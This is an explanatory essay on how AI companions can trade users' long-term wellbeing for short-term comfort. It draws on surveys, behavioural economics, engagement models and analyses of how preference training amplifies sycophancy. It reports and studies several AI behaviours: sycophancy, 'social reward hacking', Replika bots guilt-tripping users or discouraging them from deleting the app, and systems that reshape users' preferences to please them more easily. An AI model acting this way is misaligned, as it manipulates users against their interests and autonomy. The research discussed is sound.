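# Short-Term Comfort and Long-Term Wellbeing in the Design of AI Companions

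## What is the conflict between comfort now and wellbeing later?

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for an ongoing friendly, romantic or emotionally supportive relationship, whether or not its maker marketed it for that purpose. Many people find that talking to one calms or cheers them, but a conversation that does so can still leave their lives no better, or worse, months later.

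Imagine a woman who has been seeing a man for three months without either of them saying what the relationship is. He answers some of her messages within minutes and others after two days. Every night she pastes the latest exchange into a chatbot and asks whether he still cares about her. The chatbot replies that people get busy, that he did write first on Tuesday, and that the joke at the end was affectionate. She feels better and goes to sleep, but the doubt is back the next evening. Only the man can tell her, and she keeps putting off the conversation with him, partly because it might end the relationship and partly because it no longer feels urgent after the chatbot's reply.

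Each of those replies could be true, and a kind friend might have given any one of them. The harm builds up as they are repeated. After forty such evenings, she knows no more about the man than she did at the start and has missed forty chances to talk to him.

Each night she gets short-term comfort, which is relief, pleasure or reassurance during a conversation or just after it. Long-term wellbeing is how well her life goes over weeks, months or years, including her mood, her functioning and her relationships. One part of it is relational health, which covers the state of her ties with other people and the skills that maintain them, such as asking an awkward question and bearing the answer. Comfort and wellbeing often go together. If the chatbot had calmed her on the first night and she had phoned the man the next morning, the comfort would have helped. They conflict when the reply that soothes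 her most tonight is worse for her over the year than another reply would be.

### Who turns to AI for support, and why

The woman might be using an app built for companionship, such as Replika or Character.AI, or she might be using ChatGPT. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report from a workshop of researchers, companies and civil society groups, treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define companions more narrowly, as chatbots designed for emotional engagement, and report that some of these apps have tens of millions of active users. But they add that people sometimes bond with a general chatbot by accident, in the course of ordinary work. Because the narrower definition excludes those chatbots, it would leave out much of what is relevant here.

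Estimates of how common AI companionship is depend heavily on what pollsters ask. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey conducted in May of that year by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as companion users. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one purpose on a list that ranged from romantic chat to amusement. Amusement was the most common purpose, at 66% of the group, while 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, 32% had discussed their feelings, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. About one in twenty adult internet users had therefore turned to AI when lonely. General chatbots were the most widely used, with 83% of the group having used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Character.AI.

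Estimates for young people vary even more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed across several countries said they had an AI companion. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with a companion must have had one too. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere. The two figures measure different uses, which helps explain the gap. For example, a teenager who chats with an invented character every evening for fun has a companion but is not seeking mental health support.

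Very strong attachment seems rare as a share of users. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. If ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users, as their other calculations imply, that is still about a million people.

The opening case is invented, but some of the survey's written answers describe similar situations. One respondent talks to ChatGPT, but never to friends, about arguments with a boyfriend over how often they should be intimate, and writes, "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." Of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 29% had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. People can also hide their AI use from a partner. The Wheatley Institute's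 *Secret Soulmates* puts ongoing use of AI romantic companions at 10% to 15% of young adults who have a human partner, and most of these users hide it.

A chatbot is good at the job the woman gives it because it is available at any hour, can remember what she said last week, tends to agree with her, and has no needs for her to meet in return. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which drew on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, found that people valued both humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, and non-human ones, such as constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who studies Replika users, said in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025) that round-the-clock validation carries "an incredible risk of dependency".

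A human friend lacks most of these features, which is sometimes useful. By the tenth evening, a friend would be tired of the subject and would probably tell her to ask the man himself. The friend may also have met him, whereas the chatbot has only her account. A friend has bad weeks too, when the woman does the listening. As one survey respondent put it, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

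Some companies, though, design their companions to act as if they have needs. Laestadius and her colleagues studied nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021 and found that the app had told some users it was lonely and missed them. Many of these users found this unsettling, and some felt guilty that they could not give the app enough attention.

### What exactly would be lost

Whether the woman has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Three accounts dominate.

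The oldest account of wellbeing defines it as pleasure and the absence of suffering. The nightly relief then counts fully in the chatbot's favour. The anxiety that returns each morning counts against it, as does, perhaps, a worse heartbreak in the sixth month than she would have had in the third. If the relief outweighs these, there is no loss on this account.

A second account holds that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The woman wants reassurance and gets it. But she wants it because she has a stronger desire, which is for the man to care for her or, if he doesn't, to find out and stop wasting her time. Whether that desire is satisfied depends on how he actually feels about her. The chatbot changes only what she believes, so on this view she can be losing out even while she feels content.

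The third account identifies wellbeing with flourishing, which consists of close relationships, honesty, courage, and using one's abilities. On this account, she has lost the intimacy she might have had with this man or another, as well as practice in frank conversation. These would be losses even if she were cheerful throughout and wanted nothing more.

Comfort now can conflict with wellbeing later even if wellbeing is nothing more than pleasure, though people often describe the conflict as one between pleasure and flourishing. Someone who cares only about pleasure can still object to the forty evenings, because what is most pleasant tonight may not bring the most pleasure over the year. Now consider a different user, whom the chatbot soothes indefinitely and who never feels the anxiety return or wants more. People who value flourishing think this user is missing something, and strict hedonists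 disagree. Researchers face the same disagreement when they choose what to measure. Shevlin's *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, a philosophical overview, notes that people disagree about what wellbeing is and how to measure it, and that studies of companion users had relied entirely on self-reports.

### Training on approval, and "social reward hacking"

One possible reason a chatbot would keep reassuring her is the way developers train it. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers adjust it through preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone picks the better of two replies to the same message, or a user taps a thumbs-up, and the developers change the model so that replies of the favoured kind become more likely. The judgement usually comes soon after the reply, so a person comparing two answers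 to the woman's question can tell which is warmer, but not which would have led her to talk to the man in March. More generally, Bengio and colleagues list among the field's basic problems that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed statement of this worry. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Much of that work assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed while the system learns them and the person checks the result. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails once someone feels they are in a relationship with the system, because the conversations change both what the user wants and how the user judges the replies. They call for "socioaffective" alignment, which would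 assess a system by how it behaves within the social and emotional life it shares with its user over time.

Kirk and colleagues tie each of the three dilemmas that follow to a need in Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that people do well when they experience competence, autonomy and relatedness.

The dilemma of present and future selves is whether a system should give users what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit. The need at stake is competence, which includes the ability to change one's circumstances as well as cope with them. The woman copes very well with her circumstances but has not changed them.

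The dilemma of self and system concerns autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices. If forty evenings of generous readings have taught her to see the man's silences as shyness, it is hard to say how much her decision to wait is still her own. Theorists of relational autonomy, who argue that relationships help to form or undermine self-government, study this problem. Kirk and colleagues admit that nobody has a reliable way to distinguish a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

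The third dilemma concerns AI relationships and human ones. The need involved is relatedness, the experience of belonging and connection. A companion may meet part of that need for someone who is isolated. It may also make human contact harder if a person used to easy agreement becomes less able to compromise and handle conflict. Kirk and colleagues describe a possible loop in which lonely people become more attached to AI and then withdraw further from others.

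Kirk and colleagues call this kind of failure "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean. In the social version, an AI system uses relational cues such as warmth, flattery or need to shape what the user wants and perceives. This brings short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues include sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, and trace it to training for approval. They also cite Replika chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They think the most worrying cases may be those where neither the system nor the user intends this to happen, because there is no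 attacker to notice.

Social reward hacking is a useful concept but hard to apply, because its definition includes long-term harm, which nobody can identify by reading a transcript. The replies in the opening case would count as social reward hacking if they kept the woman from a conversation she needed to have, but as ordinary kindness if she was going to have it anyway. The paper also makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that most of what researchers in the wider field knew came from single sessions.

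### Three questions that people run together

Only evidence collected over time can show whether comfort and wellbeing diverge among people who use AI companions, and much of the available evidence covers comfort alone. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, but one would expect roughly that result whether or not it does them good in the long run. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, but that poll measures opinions about other people's lives. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on outcomes early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and less human contact, others find that loneliness falls, and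 others detect no effect on social health.

Even if comfort and wellbeing do diverge, training on approval may not be the cause. A chatbot never trained on user ratings might still give the woman the reassurance she asked for, because the human writing it learned from is full of people consoling each other. A company might also tune its product for engagement, measured by things such as session length or return visits. That is a business decision and would call for a different remedy. Among companion users, 35% say their bot sometimes agrees with them too much, but their reports don't establish why it does.

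Data also cannot settle whether anyone may override what the user chooses. Participants in the Stanford workshop that Linthicum describes could not agree on how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster, or on where protecting adults becomes paternalism. The woman is an adult and asked a plain question. If a chatbot declined to answer and urged her to confront the man, it would be acting on one side of the story to protect her future, which she had not asked it to do. She may also have reasons for waiting that she did not mention.

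## Why can people keep choosing something that does not serve them?

The woman in the opening case has asked the chatbot about her relationship on forty evenings and has never asked the man. Someone who knew only this would conclude that she prefers the reassurance. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. They infer what people want from what they do, assuming that people choose what they want. This is a reasonable default because people often describe their own tastes badly. Companies that run online products also depend on it because they have far more records of clicks and time spent than survey answers.

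But her forty evenings of conversation would be poor evidence of what she wants if she gives too much weight to comfort tonight, if she has come to seek reassurance she barely enjoys, or if the conversations have changed her preferences.

### Giving too much weight to tonight

Present bias is the tendency to count whatever happens now for more than the same thing later. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, review twenty years of research on it and give the usual formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If $u_t$ is how good or bad period $t$ feels, a person standing in that period values the present and future together as

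$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

The factor $\delta$ represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of each period a little more the further off it is. The factor $\beta$ applies once, to all future periods. If $\beta$ is 1, there is no present bias, and the smaller it is, the more weight the present gets relative to the future.

Suppose that a frank conversation with the man would cause the woman 6 units of discomfort that evening and bring her 8 units of benefit the next day. Let $\beta$ be 0.5 and $\delta$ be 1. Having the conversation tonight is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 to her, so she puts it off. Having it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = 1, because both the discomfort and the benefit are in the future, so she plans to have it then. When tomorrow arrives, the discomfort is immediate and the conversation is worth −2 again. She can sincerely plan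 on each of the forty evenings to have the conversation the next day, and never have it.

Economists call her naive if she believes each time that she will follow the plan, and sophisticated if she foresees that she will back out. A sophisticated person might commit herself in advance, say by promising a friend that she will ring him by Friday. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that models with at least some naivety fit real behaviour better, since people repeatedly say they will start a diet tomorrow.

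Steady impatience cannot produce this pattern. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that someone who cared just 1% more about today than tomorrow, and who discounted every later day at the same rate, would value today about 40 times as much as a day one year away. Nobody discounts the future that steeply, so even slight day-to-day impatience points to a special weight on the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin also note that thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased, can look like severe impatience in monthly data. The woman could therefore lose months without being reckless about her future on any one evening.

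Her preferences tonight contradict the ones she had yesterday about tonight, so we have to choose which to judge her by. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, the one she would take if she considered all these evenings in advance, with $\beta$ set to 1. On that view the conversation is worth 2, so she should have it. They concede that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but report that the main alternative, which uses her preferences at every point in time, often gives the same answer.

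Some of the best evidence that people overuse digital products by their own standards comes from social media. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They let one group set daily time limits on their own apps. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% did so, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they did not fully trust their future choices. For three weeks, the researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. Six weeks after the payments ended, that group was still using social media 8% less than the control group, which suggests that using it now leads people to use it more later. Combining these results with an economic model,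 Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of participants' social media use to self-control problems that habit makes worse. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the article that first reported the experiment, adds that people were partly unaware of these problems.

People can waste a third of the time they spend on a product and still be right to keep it, so overuse does not make social media bad for its users overall. The same researchers put the cost of overuse in the United States at about 20 billion dollars a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users there range from 50 billion to over 300 billion. Cutting down improved concentration but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

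The evidence on AI companions is thinner. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed what teenagers wrote about their use of Character.AI, and the most frequent theme was wanting to carry on while feeling bad about how much they used it. About 5% of the accounts described quitting and then going back. Teenagers who post about a habit online are more likely than others to be worried about it, so the study is evidence that this conflict exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

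O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn their colleagues against seeing present bias everywhere. People may act the same way out of habit, because they mispredict their future tastes, because they enjoy looking forward to something, or because bad news hurts. The woman may be delaying because she enjoys hoping or because she dreads the answer, and the record of her evenings would look the same as if she were present-biased.

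### Wanting without liking

The formula assumes that tonight's reassurance feels good. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that people can pursue something harder and harder without enjoying it any more than before. They distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again.

The distinction between wanting and liking came from experiments on rats. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that process reward, the rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more keenly, with no sign that they enjoyed it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. In their theory of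 addiction, repeated drug use can make this system over-responsive to anything associated with the drug, and the change can last for years. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. In one ten-year study that they cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol increasingly over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking* found a similar pattern among smokers, with a wider gap between wanting and liking in those who were more dependent.

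If a companion had this effect, return visits would measure how much people wanted to use it, and a company would be wrong to treat them as a sign of satisfaction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that found signs of such a gap between wanting and satisfaction.

There are good reasons not to apply all of the drug model to AI companions. Robinson and Berridge proposed it for drugs, and although they now think it fits some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, they stress that only some people are vulnerable. Most people who try heroin do not become addicted. The split between wanting and liking is also disputed. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of a reward accounts for both the effort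 to get it and the feeling on getting it. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, a week of restriction did not increase people's desire to use social networks, which is not what one would expect from a craving. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) defends the idea that people can become addicted to chatbots but reports that critics see too little evidence of impairment. Researchers can avoid the dispute over the word "addiction" by looking at what chatbot use displaces. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, defined dependence by what had become secondary to the chatbot, not simply by how often they used it.

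Robinson and Berridge describe a finding that rats are more strongly attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time. In the opening case, the chatbot is kind every night, while the man's replies are unpredictable. He may therefore be the one she can't stop checking, and the chatbot may just be a convenient way to do it.

### A well-meaning platform that still gets it wrong

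*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off. This rules out the profit motive, which people usually blame when they suspect that a product works against its users. The platform can observe how long users stay but not how well off they are, so it takes a longer session to mean a happier user. Kleinberg and his colleagues compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

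Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind. For a companion, one item would be a message and its reply. The fit is imperfect because a chatbot waits for the user to type, which gives her a moment to stop that autoplaying video does not. But a reply that ends in a question makes it easy to send one more message.

The user in the model has two selves. Her reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while it wants to continue. After each item, it still wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough, and all later items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time she could have spent elsewhere, perhaps with a friend, and $W$ is the value of that time. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item that has just ended. With probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, it wants another and she continues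 without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net gain of $v-W$. After that she would like to leave but cannot do so until an item fails to hook her. This takes $p/(1-p)$ further items on average, each of which costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected gain $S$ and expected session length $T$ are

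$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both the gain and the session length are zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v$ is 1.5, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.9. When $p$ is 0, she has the 10 exchanges she wants and gains 5. If the company changes the chatbot's style so that $p$ rises to 0.8, the average session grows to 14 exchanges and her gain falls to 1, because she did not want the last four. If the company had instead made the chatbot hold her considered interest for longer, so that she wanted all 14 exchanges, she would have gained 7. The average session is 14 exchanges in both cases, so the company cannot tell from length alone whether it has helped her or removed most of her gain.

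Suppose the platform keeps raising $p$. Her sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches about 0.83, where she has 15 exchanges and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if the platform varies only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no net gain. At a $p$ of 0.9, her expected gain is −4, so she stays away. The company sees engagement rise with every change until one of its heaviest users suddenly quits.

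Making a product harder to put down can still benefit the user if it also makes the product better, as warmth might. If each rise of 0.1 in $p$ comes with a rise of 0.04 in $v$, her best outcome is at a $p$ of 0.5, where she has 11 exchanges and gains 6, compared with 5 from a chatbot with no pull. Past that point her gain falls, while sessions continue to lengthen to nearly 19 exchanges. A company guided by session length would help her at first, but that measure would not show when further increases in $p$ began to reduce her gain.

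Longer sessions can also leave people worse off even when no impulsive self is involved. A chatbot might spread its help over more exchanges, so that she wants 20 but each is worth only 1.1. She would then gain 2 in total, compared with 5 from the original 10 exchanges. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving less per item. If all the content is about equally valuable and none of it is very moreish, session length is a good guide to how much the user benefits.

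Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they had meant to stay, which in the example would give 10 exchanges against an actual 14. It could also count how many people come at all, since long sessions with fewer visitors suggest moreish content. The second test assumes that only the reflective self opens the app, which looks doubtful for companions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on AI chatbots, found that dependent participants used them several times a day and that their use had increased a lot. It suggests that frequency and growth of use may be better signs of dependence than session length. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues on session length, but it also means that a user who keeps coming back may not have thought it over and approved.

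The model takes the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical decision, not a finding. It also assumes that users do not change over time, though Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding habit formation in later work.

### When the product changes the user

A small extension, which is not in the paper, shows how much the result depends on the user's circumstances staying the same. At a $p$ of 0.9, the woman stayed away from the chatbot because her time was worth 1 elsewhere. Suppose her friendships weaken over the next year, so that $W$ falls to 0.5, while the chatbot stays the same. The wanted part of a session now brings her 10 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 10 and the unwanted part takes away 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. This leaves her a net gain of 5.5, so she comes back and stays for 19 exchanges.

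Given the options she has now, she is choosing well, and if surveyed, she would honestly say that she is better off with the chatbot than without it. But those 19 units of time would once have brought her 19 elsewhere, and with the chatbot they bring 15. The chatbot deserves credit for helping if her friendships faded because she moved to another city, but if it caused them to fade, it is filling a gap that it made. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only evidence about what happens to people's relationships can show which one is true.

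In that example her tastes stayed constant and only her alternatives shrank. Tastes can change as well, and then it is unclear what counts as serving her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise her satisfaction over time. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. The Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified. (Philosophers discuss a related problem as adaptive preferences, wants that people have fitted to their circumstances.)

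To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues take the standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts step by step for a reward, and let the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system can alter. Their simplest example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences but converts him, so each later one scores +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, the total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third, so the best policy is to convert him.

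One could object that Bob's later enthusiasm should not count because the system produced it. But the same numbers could also describe a lonely man who hates it when his companion urges him to ring his sister, rings her anyway, and comes to be glad of the urging. Most people would want to count his later view. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that retelling an example can reverse one's judgement without changing the mathematics, so the formal structure alone may not settle which preferences ought to count. They examine eight possible answers and find drawbacks to each.

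| Which preferences judge the outcome | Why this is attractive | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving of it |
| Those she had at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change her | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown, or make her later self miserable |
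| Those she would have developed without the AI | She can still grow in her own way | The AI cannot help her grow beyond that, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Those of each moment, provided the AI leaves their development alone | It rules out influence altogether | There may be almost nothing left for the AI to do |
| Those of the present moment, with the future ignored | The system cannot plan to change her | It can still change her by accident, and it is less capable |
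| One set that somebody has picked as correct | The goal is clear | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| All of them, each with a veto if the AI leaves it worse off than no AI would | No version of her loses out | Often the only option that passes is to do nothing |

Holding an assistant to a user's initial preferences can harm the user, though it may seem cautious. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers fit it to what a user, Charlie, approves of at the outset. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push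 him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Another proposal is to lengthen the horizon, the period over which a system counts the effects of its actions. This would fix some problems, such as clickbait, which a system that looks only one step ahead will serve because users lose trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people slowly and benefit from the result. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person's preferences can change once, irreversibly. They prove that if she would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could be without it, a system that counts her reactions far enough ahead will always bring the change about. A chatbot that counted the woman's reactions over the whole year might learn to help her talk to the man, but it might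 equally learn that she is easier to satisfy once she has stopped hoping for much from him.

These toy examples assume that the designer knows everything about what a person wants and how that will change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes the difficulty worse, because the difficulty persists even with perfect information. Their model also has no direct way to represent a preference about being influenced, such as "I don't mind changing my mind, but I don't want you to do it for me." They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

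### Leaving it to the user to steer

If designers cannot determine what a user really wants, perhaps she can show them by how she uses the product. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out what this would take. The user again has two selves, but the reflective one now decides only whether to engage, and the impulsive one decides for how long. The system offers either tempting or more rewarding content, and it favours whichever holds people longer. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if that delays their progress.

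A user who would be better off with the other mode can teach the system this by refusing to engage when it affirms her. Refusing costs her something, because affirmation is worth having. How hard the system is to move also depends on everybody else. If enough users share her interests, the system gives way easily. If most of them are happy with affirmation, it needs more persuading, and she will refuse consistently only if she looks far enough ahead. When $r_b$ is the reward from the better content and $r_a$ the reward from the tempting content, her horizon, counted in interactions, must be longer than

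$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If real help is worth 10 to a user and affirmation 5, she needs to look just over 2 interactions ahead. That figure rises to 5 if affirmation is worth 8, and to 10 if it is worth 9. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the comfort is nearly as good as the help. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead engages fully with the tempting content, and in Shirali's terms the algorithm has aligned her to its objective.

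This is easier when the user can object with little effort. Suppose she can press a button to show that she doesn't want this kind of reply. She can then make her point without giving up the conversation. If help is worth 10 to her, affirmation is worth 8, affirming conversations last twice as long as helpful ones, and pressing the button takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

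Shirali assumes that users know which content is better for them and that the system infers their strategy perfectly. The woman would find it hard to meet the first assumption. On a bad evening, she would have to turn down the reply she most wants to hear for a benefit she may not know she is missing. A present-biased user would keep planning to start refusing tomorrow, and a user whose preferences had already shifted would see no reason to refuse.

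## How does training on users' approval push a model towards comfort?

Preference training only requires people to show which replies they like, whereas users who steer a chatbot by refusing to engage, as in Shirali's model, have to do so deliberately.

### From a choice between two replies to a chatbot's habits

In the standard form, people choose between two replies. They are usually paid raters who follow written guidelines, but they can also be users. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.

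They then train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score, so that its scores fit the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. A score means nothing on its own. Only the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will pick, whatever their reasons.

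Finally, the developers train the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. They also penalise it for moving too far from its starting version, because a chatbot that chases the score alone can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this step. If $k$ is the strength of the training, the new probability of a reply $y$ is

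$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. When there are only two possible replies, the odds of the first against the second are multiplied by $e^{k(r_1 - r_2)}$.

### Where the later weeks drop out

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chatbot could answer the woman in the opening case in one of two ways. A reassuring reply is worth +3 to her this evening and −1 in each of the next five weeks, because she puts off talking to the man. A frank reply, which points out that only he can tell her, is worth −1 this evening and +1 in each of those five weeks.

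If a rater judges the replies by how they feel at the end of the turn, the reassuring reply is worth 4 more than the frank one, and the rater picks it about 98% of the time. Over the full five weeks, the reassuring reply is worth −2 and the frank one +4, so a rater who could look back and count everything would pick reassurance about once in 400 times.

Raters choose before the later effects happen, so those effects can influence the label only through the raters' guesses. Hiring more raters would only measure the 98% more precisely, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce it more closely.

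Training then shifts the chatbot's replies towards this preference. If the original chatbot reassured her in 20% of its replies, training at a strength of 0.5 would raise that share to 65%, and at a strength of 1 to 93%. If the scores had come from the five-week totals instead, training at a strength of 0.5 would have cut the share to about 1%.

Even a short delay before rating would help in this example. After two weeks, a rater would be equally likely to pick either reply, and after three, they would pick the frank one 88% of the time. This is why training on feedback that people give in hindsight is attractive.

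The bias also doesn't arise if raters foresee the later weeks and care enough about them. If a rater gives those weeks a weight of $w$, the reassuring reply is worth $3 - 5w$ and the frank one $-1 + 5w$, so the frank one is worth more whenever $w$ is above 0.4. With the present bias of 0.5 from the earlier example, a rater who foresaw everything would pick reassurance only 27% of the time. Failing to foresee what the reply will lead to is therefore enough to cause the problem here, while moderate impatience alone is not. Paid raters can follow an instruction to think ahead, but they know only what is in the conversation, and the woman herself can't be sure that tonight's comfort will lead to another week's delay.

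The bias also disappears when comfort and benefit coincide. If reassurance calmed her enough to ring the man the next morning, it might be worth +1 in each later week as well, making it the better reply both immediately and over time. Someone who cannot sleep before an exam may simply need calming down. Training on approval goes wrong only where the reply people prefer immediately differs from the one that serves them later, and the formula doesn't show how often that happens.

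### How often reward models favour agreement

The evidence is better on factual questions, where researchers know which reply is right. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief exactly when the average of $e^{kr}$ is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones, where $r$ is a reply's score and $k$ is the strength of training. Weak training favours whichever group has the higher average score. Strong training can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score worse on average, because a few of them may score very high. The size of the shift also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training, and one that almost never agreed with a given false belief will hardly change.

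They then used several public reward models to score replies to questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Next, they had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which takes less computation than training and serves as a substitute for it. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest. Optimising for approval therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

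Raters are probably less reliable on the woman's question than on factual ones, because they cannot look up whether the man cares about her. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, as with a thumbs-up button, because any misconceptions in the message also affect the ratings. They did not test this conjecture.

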